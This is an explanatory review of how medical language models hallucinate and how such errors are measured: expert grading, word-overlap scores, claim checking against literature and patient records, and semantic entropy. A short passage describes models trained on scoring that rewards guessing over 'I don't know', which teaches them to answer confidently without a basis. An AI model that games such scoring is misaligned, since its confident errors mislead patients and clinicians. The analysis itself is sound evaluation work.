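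This comparison doesn't settle whether medical-domain models hallucinate more than general ones. It measured performance on medical benchmarks, and the two products' results depend on the documents they retrieve as well as on their models.

In a fair test, researchers would train one copy of a base model on medical text and another on the same amount of general text, give both the same instruction tuning, and count the false statements in their answers to ordinary clinical questions. MedGemma and Gemma 3 come closer to this than most pairs because MedGemma was built from Gemma 3. Testing both on trap questions and free-text answers would be more informative than comparing another old medical model with the newest general ones.

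### What EyeGPT's results count

The strongest evidence for specialising in ophthalmology comes from studies that compare a specialised model with the model it was built from. The eye model LEME, for instance, scored higher for correctness than a Llama 2 model. Chen and colleagues also measured hallucinations in their study of EyeGPT. They built EyeGPT by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on about 82,000 examples, selected from medical conversations and examination questions by searching for eye-related words.

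The researchers wrote 120 questions that patients and medical students might ask about 12 eye conditions. According to their abstract, 97 answers (80.8%) from the original Llama 2 contained hallucinations, compared with 53 (44.2%) from the best fine-tuned version. The drop suggests a large benefit from medical training, though the figures depend on how the researchers defined a hallucination and what else changed between the two versions.

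Two ophthalmologists scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, without knowing which version had written it. (The four in the abstract include others who did different parts of the evaluation.) An answer counted as a hallucination if its average score was below 4, so one score of 4 and one of 3 were enough. An incomplete or vague answer could therefore count even if it contained no invented statement. The figures measure the share of answers that were not accurate enough, which is not a hallucination rate in the usual sense.

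The fine-tuned versions also had a new instruction to act as an ophthalmologist and to answer patients with care and students with patience. Chen and colleagues tested this instruction on the original Llama 2 too, so its effect can be separated from that of fine-tuning.

| Round | Version | Answers below 4 for accuracy | Total score (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original Llama 2 | 97 of 120 | 9.30 |
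| 1 | Llama 2 with the instruction | 61 of 120 | 12.79 |
| 1 | Best fine-tuned version, with the instruction | 53 of 120 | 13.79 |
| 2 | Best fine-tuned version, with the instruction | 71 of 120 | 13.08 |
| 2 | The same, with textbook retrieval | 57 of 120 | 15.14 |

The count fell by 44 answers. The instruction alone accounts for 36 of these and fine-tuning for the other 8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models also received a total score combining accuracy, understandability, trustworthiness and empathy. Two of the three fine-tuned versions scored 12.95 and 12.83, almost the same as the original model with the instruction.

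When the doctors graded the best fine-tuned version again at least a month later, the count rose from 53 to 71. This increase of 18 is more than twice the apparent effect of fine-tuning. The team had chosen this version because it scored highest in the first round, so part of its lead may have been luck that did not recur. Small changes in how strictly the doctors graded could also move many answers across the cutoff of 4. The difference in total scores between the two rounds was not statistically significant.

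Retrieval from 14 ophthalmology textbooks lowered the count from 71 to 57 within the second round. The results therefore favor a good instruction and good source documents over fine-tuning, at least for a small model from 2023. They also count against the view that medical training is always harmful, because they do not show that fine-tuning increased hallucination.

### How training could make hallucination worse

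Medical training could increase hallucination by teaching a model new facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of new facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They checked which facts a Google model could already recall correctly, then fine-tuned copies of it on question-answer pairs with different proportions of familiar and new facts.

The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. One explanation is that training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to answer confidently whether or not it has a basis. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the new ones.

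Medical fine-tuning could have the same effect, because its data is likely to contain many facts that are new to a small general model, such as details of rare diseases. But the experiment used short questions about encyclopedic facts, such as a person's place of birth, and did not test medical models. It also covered only fine-tuning. Continued pretraining on millions of papers presents the same facts in many contexts and may teach them better.

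EyeGPT doesn't show the predicted decline. Its best version was trained longest, for 10,000 steps, or about three passes through the data. The versions trained for 2,000 and 3,500 steps scored lower. However, Chen and colleagues did not check which facts Llama 2 had already learned, and three passes may be too few for the decline to appear.

The second mechanism, described by Kalai and colleagues, is scoring that favors a guess over "I don't know". Many medical models learn directly from tests scored this way. The training data for both PMC-LLaMA and EyeGPT included multiple-choice exam questions. A model trained on thousands of these gets practice in picking an answer and very little in declining to. This may be why the medical models in *CLINIC* rarely admitted being unsure, although nobody has compared them with their base models to check.

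Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If t is the required confidence, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model gains from answering only when it is confident enough. If the test requires 90% confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be 9 points.

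The Med-HALT hallucination test deducts only 0.25 points for a wrong answer, so a model gains points on average by answering whenever it has a more than 20% chance of being right. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and earns an average of 0.0625 points. The formula also deducts 0.25 points for any response that doesn't match the correct one, which would include "I don't know". Training a medical model to do well on this test would therefore teach it to guess.

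Neither mechanism is specific to medicine, and developers can counter both. They can stop fine-tuning early, leave facts that are new to the model to retrieval, and include training questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". In *MedHallu* (2025), models that judged other models' answers were more precise when they were allowed to answer "not sure". General models could also outperform medical ones at this task when they received the relevant knowledge. A medical model trained to answer "I don't know" might score lower on examinations that reward guessing, so its developer would have to publish the number of wrong answers alongside the number of right ones to show the benefit.

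## Checking answers against experts, reference texts and sources

A reader who doubts an answer can ask a clinician, compare it with one a clinician wrote, or look up its claims in a medical source. Researchers use the same methods on large numbers of answers. They can give the whole answer a single score or judge each claim separately. Judging each claim helps to locate errors, but it adds steps at which the check can fail.

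### Expert grading

*MedHEval* (2025) tests models that answer questions about medical images. People use a rubric to score reference answers written by GPT-4, giving each a mark from 0 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and completeness. For accuracy, 5 means no factual errors, 4 allows small errors that barely affect the meaning, and 0 means the answer is entirely wrong or misleading.

Graders should not know which model wrote an answer, because a model's reputation can influence the mark. At least two people should grade each answer, so that researchers can see how much the marks depend on the grader. Graders can also change their standards between sessions, as may have happened in the EyeGPT study.

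In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passages from medical textbooks and had it write a question and an answer from each. Medically trained annotators compared each pair with its passage and found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 pairs (19.7%). The prompt contained the passage, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The figure doesn't measure how often the model misleads patients, because the model also wrote the questions and irrelevant answers counted as hallucinations.

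The team also concludes that hallucinations nearly always look convincing, because 98.8% of the answers received the top mark for plausibility. But the annotators were rating how relevant each item was to general practice, so a false answer about a common condition could get the top mark even if it convinced no one.

The agreement figures need care as well. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.92 for judgements of whether an item was valid. A version of the statistic for groups of raters, Fleiss' kappa, averaged only 0.23. The short-answer items help to explain the low figure. Pairs of annotators judged 410 of them and disagreed on 15, so they agreed 96.34% of the time. If one annotator objected in each of those 15 cases and no item drew two objections, 15 of the 820 judgements were objections, and chance agreement would be 96.41%:

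κ = (0.9634 − 0.9641) / (1 − 0.9641) ≈ −0.019

That is the published value. The annotators agreed on almost every short-answer item, but apparently never agreed that one was faulty.

The 0.92 is a quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two marks. On a scale of Bad, Okay and Good, a split between Good and Bad counts four times as much as a split between Good and Okay. With only two labels the weighting makes no difference, so the two kappas should be close. The gap may come from how the team averaged results over pairs of annotators.

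In a second experiment, clinicians marked anonymous answers from eight models as Bad, Okay or Good and ranked them from best to worst. Agreement on the marks, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.57 to 0.61. The correlation between two clinicians' rankings averaged only 0.06 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. Marks are therefore a better basis than rankings for comparing models of similar quality. Some types of question also produced more errors. Asking which drug is not safe, instead of which is safe, raised the hallucination rate by 6 to 9%. When asked for all the contraindications to the diabetes drug metformin, six of the eight models left out true ones or added unsupported ones.

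Some rubrics list facts that a good answer to a specific question should contain. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested such rubrics, including those that doctors wrote for OpenAI's HealthBench. They inserted one clinical error into each answer and had a language model score the original and the altered version by the same criteria. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. These rubrics can catch an error only if one of their criteria covers the fact that is wrong.

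Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, then judged whether the planted errors would change a diagnosis or treatment. Two people reviewed each of 117 errors, and 80.3% of their judgements were "yes". They agreed on 81 errors (69.2%). These figures imply that both reviewers answered "yes" for 76 errors and "no" for 5, and that they split over the other 36. Two people who each answer "yes" at random 80.3% of the time would agree on 68.4%, so kappa is about 0.03. Most of the errors probably mattered, but the reviewers did not reliably agree on the exceptions.

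### Word overlap with a reference answer

Software can grade answers much faster if an expert has already written a good answer to each question. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. It then combines two fractions:

precision = length of the shared sequence / words in the model's answer

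recall = length of the shared sequence / words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers call the combination of precision and recall F1, and also use it to score error detectors. A detector's recall is its sensitivity, and its precision is its positive predictive value.

Suppose the reference answer is "Do not rub the eye after the injury", which has eight words.

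| Model's answer | Shared sequence | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rub the eye after the injury" | 6 words | 6/6 | 6/8 | 0.86 |
| "Keep your hands away from the injured eye" | 2 words ("the", "eye") | 2/8 | 2/8 | 0.25 |

The dangerous answer scores more than three times as high as the safe one. The ROUGE-L scores for LEME and the models compared with it measure word overlap, so they are weak evidence of which answers were right.

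BERTScore compares the meanings of two texts instead of counting exact word matches. A language model converts each token into an embedding that reflects the surrounding words too. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, then averages these similarities over the reference answer's tokens for recall and over the tokens of the answer being checked for precision. "Keep your hands away" would now get partial credit for its similarity to "do not rub".

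The dangerous answer would still score well. Suppose each of its six words matches its partner in the reference with a similarity of 0.95, and the best matches for the reference's other two words, "do" and "not", are 0.60. (These numbers are invented.) Precision is 0.95, recall is (6 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60)/8, or 0.86, and the combined score is 0.90. Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026) decided against BERTScore as a main measure in *CuraView*, a study of errors in hospital documents, because a wrong dose or a missing "no" can reverse the clinical meaning of a sentence and leave it very similar to the original.

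### Reference answers split into statements

In *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) also compared models' answers with reference answers, but one statement at a time. They selected 1,212 questions that patients had asked on K Health, an online medical service, and the company's doctors wrote answers to 201 of them. GPT-4 split these answers into statements, and doctors corrected about 7% of its output. The doctors labelled 892 of the resulting 1,589 statements "must have", meaning an answer has to include them to be medically accurate, and the rest "nice to have".

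A language model then decides whether an answer includes, contradicts or does not mention each statement. This gives two measures:

comprehensiveness = must-have statements included / all must-have statements

hallucination rate = number of statements contradicted

For instance, the doctors wrote that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with the antidepressant Zoloft may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. One model's answer was that the two drugs have no known major interactions, which counts as one contradiction.

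To test the automatic labels, three doctors labelled 402 statements. Pairs of doctors agreed 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.70), and GPT-4's labels matched the doctors' majority label 83.0% of the time.

| Model | Must-have statements included | Contradictions per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca (medical, 7 billion parameters) | 31.4% | 56.7 |
| Mistral (general, 7 billion) | 47.6% | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 23.9 |
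| GPT-4 with three sample answers in the prompt | 67.7% | 25.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with sample answers and retrieval | 62.9% | 15.4 |

Even the most complete set of answers left out about a third of what the doctors considered essential. K-QA's main strength is that it measures such omissions, which a check of the claims in an answer can't detect. It also reports contradictions and comprehensiveness together, so a model that avoids contradictions by giving very little information will score low on comprehensiveness.

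However, the hallucination rate is seriously limited because it counts only contradictions of the doctors' statements. If a model invents a side effect that the doctors did not mention, the rate does not count it as an error. This problem grows with the length of the answer. Google's Bard averaged 242 words and the doctors 89, so much of what Bard wrote may have had no counterpart in the reference.

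### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim verification covers the added material as well, because it starts from the model's answer. It has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader can understand on their own.
2. Search a trusted collection for passages about each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. Divide the number of claims with each label by the total.

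Citation checks such as SourceCheckup use the sources that an answer lists. In this method, the checker finds its own sources, so it can also test an answer that lists none.

Suppose a patient asks how to use latanoprost, a common eye drop for glaucoma, and a model answers: "Latanoprost lowers the pressure in your eye. Use it every morning and evening, and keep unopened bottles in the fridge. It can darken the iris, but this fades when you stop. Green tea makes the drops work better." The checker retrieves the drug's US label.

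| Claim | Evidence in the label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Latanoprost lowers eye pressure. | It reduces raised eye pressure. | Supported |
| Patients should use latanoprost twice a day. | Once a day, in the evening; more frequent use may weaken the effect. | Contradicted |
| Unopened bottles of latanoprost belong in the fridge. | Refrigerate unopened bottles. | Supported |
| Latanoprost can darken the iris. | It can increase brown pigment in the iris. | Supported |
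| Darkening of the iris from latanoprost fades after treatment stops. | The change is likely to be permanent. | Contradicted |
| Green tea makes latanoprost work better. | None | Unverifiable |

Three of the six claims are supported, two contradict the label and one can't be verified. The error rate is 33% if only contradictions count as errors and 50% if unverifiable claims count too. Both rates weight every claim equally, although the claim about using the drops twice a day matters more than the one about where to keep the bottle. They also don't count the answer's failure to say that patients should take out contact lenses before using the drops.

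*MedAgent-R1* (2026) requires its annotators to split an answer into claims that each contain one fact. For example, they must split "Metformin is first-line and reduces HbA1c by 1–1.5%" in two (HbA1c is a measure of long-term blood sugar). But splitting can remove a condition that a claim needs to be true. If an answer tells a patient with an infected cornea to stop wearing contact lenses, the checker has to write the claim as "People with an infected cornea should stop wearing contact lenses", because "People should stop wearing contact lenses" is false as a general claim.

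Manes and colleagues met the same problem with drugs for high blood pressure. Their doctors kept "either ACE or ARBs, but not both" as one statement because splitting it would lose the warning against combining these types of drug. *MedSNIP* (2026) turns this into a rule that a claim should be merged with its neighbours if a reader could not verify it medically on its own. In one of its tests, the checker also receives the full answer, but may use it only to interpret the claim, not as evidence.

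Splitting can even create errors. *VeriFact* describes a summary that listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The software extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no sense. Different models also split the same text differently. *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes, reports that Gemini produced relevant and correct facts while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. Because the error rate is calculated by dividing by the number of claims, changing the model that does the splitting can change the error rate of the same answer.

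### MedScore and errors that searches miss

Researchers first tested this method mostly on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. MedScore adapts it to medical answers by writing claims that keep the conditions under which they apply, such as pregnancy, and comparing them with passages from medical literature. Its original version labels each claim true or false. A "true" label generally requires exact supporting evidence, so "false" can mean either that a source contradicts the claim or that the search found nothing useful.

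Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, replaced these verdicts with four: supported, refuted, no evidence, and ambiguous (when the retrieved passages conflict). They tested the system on MedExpert, a set of 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy care in which clinicians had marked the false parts. For each claim, the system retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, and GPT-5.4 gave the verdict. The table shows the share of errors that the system found. SciFact, included for comparison, consists of claims that experts wrote from research articles.

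| Verdicts counted as an error | MedExpert | MedExpert, double-checked subset | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 17.0% | 25.6% | 81.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 33.9% | 41.9% | 86.9% |
| Anything except supported | 45.1% | 55.8% | 97.0% |

Even under the broadest rule, the system missed more than half of the errors in MedExpert. The published F1 of 5.7% for that rule implies a precision of about 3%, so roughly 97 of every 100 flags did not match an error clinicians had marked. Some of those flags may mark real errors the clinicians missed. In the subset that clinicians had double-checked, precision was 47.1%, perhaps because errors were more common there.

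Huang and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between MedExpert and SciFact. First, the collection contains about 90% of the passages needed to judge SciFact's claims, but no passage may exist about a claim that a chatbot invented. Second, when a relevant passage exists, the search has to find it among millions of others. Third, a passage on the right subject may not match the claim. For example, an answer might say that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight.

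Better components helped only a little. On the double-checked subset, the share of errors refuted ranged from 18.6% to 25.6% depending on the search method. Mistral Small 3, an older and much smaller model than GPT-5.4, refuted more of the errors (34.9%). Google's MedGemma refuted 16.3%, twice as many as the general model Gemma 3 (8.1%), which has the same architecture and pretraining. Medical training therefore seems to have helped, but MedGemma still missed more than four-fifths of the errors. The weak results for all six models suggest that a low rate of contradicted claims is poor evidence that a free-text medical answer is correct.

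### Checking statements against a patient's record

A patient's record is much smaller than the medical literature, and most of it is about that patient. *VeriFact* splits both the text being checked and the record into short statements, retrieves the parts of the record closest to each claim, and uses Llama 3.1 to classify whether they support it. One hospital summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so the system labelled the claim Not Supported.

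The test used summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, which yielded 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and other doctors settled cases where all three disagreed. The labels are available to other researchers through PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026). On summaries written by a language model, the system matched the clinicians' final label for 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. Results improved as the system retrieved more facts from the record for each claim, up to 50, the most the hardware allowed.

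*VeriFact* presents this as better than the average clinician, because clinicians agreed with each other less often (on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences). But it compares the system with a majority view and the clinicians with other individuals. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, while only one clinician in three differs from the majority. A single clinician therefore differs from the majority about half as often as two clinicians differ from each other. By this estimate, clinicians match the majority on about 94% of claims and 92% of sentences, although counting each clinician's own vote toward the majority raises these figures somewhat. The system's performance is probably close to a clinician's, but the data do not show that it is better.

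Agreement was lower on doctor-written summaries, at about 79% even with the two negative labels merged. Those doctors had talked to the patient and read notes that were missing from the dataset, so some of what they wrote could not be confirmed from the record. The same will happen when a doctor adds new information to a model's draft.

Ye and colleagues' system, CuraView, also checks discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when patients leave. It first turns the record into a network that links the patient to diagnoses, drugs and test results. It then grades the evidence for each sentence:

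| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The summary and the medication list name the same drug. |
| E2 | Indirect support | The summary mentions diabetes, and the patient takes metformin. |
| E3 | No support | The summary mentions an operation that appears nowhere in the record. |
| E4 | Contradiction | The summary gives aspirin 325 mg, and the record gives 81 mg. |

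Ye and colleagues used a language model to insert errors into real summaries, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find them, and tested it on 1,103 sentences from 50 other patients. The trained model found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its E4 flags were correct. Two simpler methods that searched the record as plain text had a precision of about 50%, but the comparison is not exact because they had to judge the consistency of every sentence.

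The inserted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, since the same process produced the training and test examples. The system was also poor at identifying the type of error. Its F1 was 0.60 for wrong numbers, 0.15 for reversed negatives and 0.11 for invented facts.

The low score for invented facts matters because they may be the most common error in practice. When Ye and colleagues ran the system on 25 summaries written by Meditron, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of those 45 as invented facts. No doctor checked these flags, so the resulting 29% hallucination rate for Meditron is very uncertain. Some flags could be false alarms like one in the main test, where the system flagged a correct statement about intravenous fluids because the fluids were not in the list of procedures.

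### Whether a detector marks the right passage

A doctor can correct an answer faster if a detector marks the false passage. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors mark the right passage. They inserted one error into each of 300 medical statements, so they knew where each error was, and could score 295 of the statements.

Detectors that mark large pieces of text are more likely to find an error by chance. If one of a text's three sentences contains the error, a random choice is right a third of the time, but a random choice among twelve short phrases would usually miss. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with random choices among pieces of the same kind.

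| Method | Marks | Found the error | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each clause against the evidence | Clauses | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | Sentences | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| FAVA, a model trained to mark errors | Passages of any length | 55.3% | about 18.8% |
| AdaTriple, which extracts linked facts | Pairs of terms and their relation | 39.3% | 36.0% |

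AdaTriple, the researchers' own earlier system, did no better than chance. It breaks text into facts such as "drug X treats disease Y", which should make its decisions easy to inspect. But for 41% of the statements, none of the extracted facts overlapped the error, so the system could not mark it. Its F1 for deciding whether a whole answer was wrong was 0.609, the second highest of five methods. Flagging every answer would score higher, at 0.667, on a test where half the answers are wrong.

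The scoring counts only words of four or more letters and excludes common ones, so it cannot test whether a detector finds a changed dose or a missing "not".

If nobody inserted an error word by word, it may not be confined to a particular phrase. Chen and colleagues also had three language models mark the false passages in 40 hallucinated answers from MedHallu. The models largely agreed, but a human expert who reviewed 18 of the marked passages accepted only 1. Most of the answers reversed a study's whole conclusion, so no single phrase was at fault. For such answers, a warning about the conclusion would be more useful than a highlighted phrase.

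### Unreliable sources and the cost of experts

A check can only be as accurate as its source. Guidelines and reference answers both go out of date, and somebody then has to rewrite the reference answers. Huang and colleagues added current web pages from trusted sites, but this did not solve the problem because many claims still had no matching evidence.

Patient records contain errors too. Doctors copy old notes into new ones, so a wrong diagnosis can remain in the record after someone has corrected it, and the system in *VeriFact* would treat it as true. If a new patient has almost no record, the system labels true statements Not Addressed.

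Experts can resolve many of these cases, but their time is expensive. The 201 answers in K-QA took about 400 hours and cost $26,000, or two hours and $129 each. Splitting the answers and labelling the statements took another 50 hours. Checking existing text is faster per item. Colelough and colleagues' annotators needed about two minutes for each judgement, and the clinicians in *VeriFact* spent 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 labels, or 2.4 minutes each. At that speed, three clinicians checking an answer with 20 claims would need 2.4 hours in total, or about $156 at K-QA's rate of $65 an hour.

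Ye and colleagues put the cost of running their system through a commercial model at about four cents per patient. Hospitals could afford that for every summary, but they would still need clinicians to review the flags and check a sample of the sentences the system passed.

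## Detecting errors from a model's own uncertainty

Other methods detect errors by examining the model that gave the answer, so they need neither experts, who are expensive, nor a literature search, which may find nothing about the claim. A model that has learned a fact well should give the same answer every time it is asked, while a model that is inventing an answer will probably give different ones. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a sign of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times and got three different dates, so at least two were clearly wrong even to someone who didn't know the real date.

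Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D. The researchers call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that which answer appears depends on chance. If a model has instead learned a misconception from its training text, it repeats the same wrong answer each time, and asking again does not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with these errors, so its value depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary.

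### Token probability

The cheapest measure of uncertainty uses numbers that the model has already computed. Each token in an answer had a probability when the software picked it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. Longer answers have smaller products simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually average the logarithms instead. A common version is perplexity:

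perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

Here x is the question, sᵢ is the i-th token of the answer and N is the number of tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 1.41. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1.

This measure mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that has learned what latanoprost does could begin its answer with "It lowers", "Latanoprost reduces" or "The drops bring down". The probability is split among these openings, so each answer looks less certain even though they all mean the same thing. Long sentences can look too certain, because a single doubtful token, such as the number in a dose, has little effect on the average.

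### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. The calculation has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Compute how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

In the second step, software groups two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. "Use it every evening" entails "Use it once a day", but the reverse does not hold because a patient could use the drops once a day in the morning, so these answers would go into different groups. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge entailment and included the question in the prompt so that a one-word answer could match a full sentence.

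The third step uses the standard formula for entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the probability of group c. The full version calculates p(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, counts answers instead, so a group with 7 of the 10 answers has a p(c) of 0.7. This version uses only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats.

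The answers in this table are invented, but the questions concern the same drug label as the worked example in the previous section.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| How often should a patient use latanoprost? | 7 "once a day", 2 "twice a day", 1 "three times a day" | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats |
| What does latanoprost do to eye pressure? | 10 "lowers it" | −(1 × ln 1) = 0 |
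| Does darkening of the iris fade after treatment stops? | 10 "yes" | −(1 × ln 1) = 0 |

Entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30 nats if all ten answers had different meanings. According to the label, darkening of the iris is likely to be permanent, so all ten answers to the last question are false, yet they score the same as the ten true answers about eye pressure. No threshold can separate these two cases, even with a hundred more answers.

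Another limitation is that semantic entropy describes the question rather than a particular answer. If the patient who asked how often to use the drops happened to receive the correct answer, "once a day", a warning would be a false alarm about that answer, though it would reasonably reflect the model's uncertainty.

Grouping can also make a model seem uncertain when its answers differ only in detail. One model, asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although every answer was right. The same could happen in medicine with "a beta blocker" and "timolol", a drug of that type.

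Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, one from the life sciences. Across the 30 pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated from wording alone averaged 0.691. A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers averaged 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions differed from its training questions, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

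Checking whole paragraphs takes more steps, because two answers may cover different facts without contradicting each other. For short biographies written by GPT-4, the team split each text into claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the software computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people. Checking a long clinical answer this way would require generating dozens of extra answers.

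### Tests on medical questions

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in a single specialty, in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*. They turned more than 1,600 multiple-choice questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists into short-answer questions. The questions came from a private collection, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The model answered each question ten times and got about half of them right.

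| Answers tested | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Part One (mainly knowledge) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Part Two (mainly clinical reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Under 15 characters | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Over 60 characters | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All, at a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy was better than perplexity throughout, and its discrete version did almost as well as the full one (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.76). An AUROC of 0.76 is high enough to help decide which answers to check first, but far too low to trust the other answers without checking them.

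Three specialists then reviewed 105 of the questions. With their marks as the standard, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for semantic entropy and fell to 0.57 for perplexity. The specialists accepted the shared meaning as correct 90% of the time when all ten answers fell into one group, but accepted the larger group's meaning 11% of the time when there were two groups.

The 0.97 is probably too high. The specialists marked the groups separately from the single answer with the lowest perplexity. If there is only one group, that answer belongs to it, so the two marks should nearly always match. Yet the specialists accepted the group 90% of the time and the answer 57% of the time, so the scores for semantic entropy and perplexity seem to reflect different marking standards.

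Errors in grouping may also have inflated the score. The software grouped the answers correctly for only 30% of the questions, and a group that mixes several meanings can't match the official answer. A question with several groups was therefore likely to count as wrong regardless of what the model had learned. The published percentages imply that the specialists accepted the largest group for only 22 of the 105 questions (21%), compared with 50% when GPT-4o marked the full set. GPT-4o made marking errors too, as Penny-Dimri and colleagues point out, so the true AUROC may lie between 0.76 and 0.97.

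Multiple-choice questions avoid the grouping problem, because software can group answers by the option the model chose. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) used 1,810 such questions from eleven specialties to compare ways of measuring uncertainty in ten open models. Semantic entropy performed best overall, and worked well even for a model with 3 billion parameters. Token probability did poorly. So did asking a model to state its certainty, though larger models did better at this. Uncertainty measures did not consistently detect errors better in the two medical models than in the general ones.

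The reliability of the scores also varied by specialty and question type. A threshold that a hospital sets using cardiology questions may therefore catch a different share of errors in neurology.

Semantic entropy can also be used to decide which questions a model should not answer. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) rejected questions about medical images when the entropy exceeded 0.3. Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the remaining ones for GPT-4o, and from 54.8% to 63.8% for GPT-4.1. The threshold is strict, since even when nine out of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.33 nats and the question is rejected. Even so, GPT-4.1 was wrong on more than a third of the questions that passed, which suggests that it often gave the same wrong answer consistently.

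### When newer models repeat the same error

Consistent errors may be a bigger problem in recent models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven sets of non-medical questions. Depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4 on five of the sets.

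| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous general questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On four of these sets, semantic entropy was no better than guessing, even though the model did not always repeat the same answer. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, without testing for entailment, and two long answers that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings. The graded measure uses the same embeddings but keeps small differences instead of grouping the answers. On the financial summaries, it scored 0.75 and semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the answers differed in ways that the grouping discarded.

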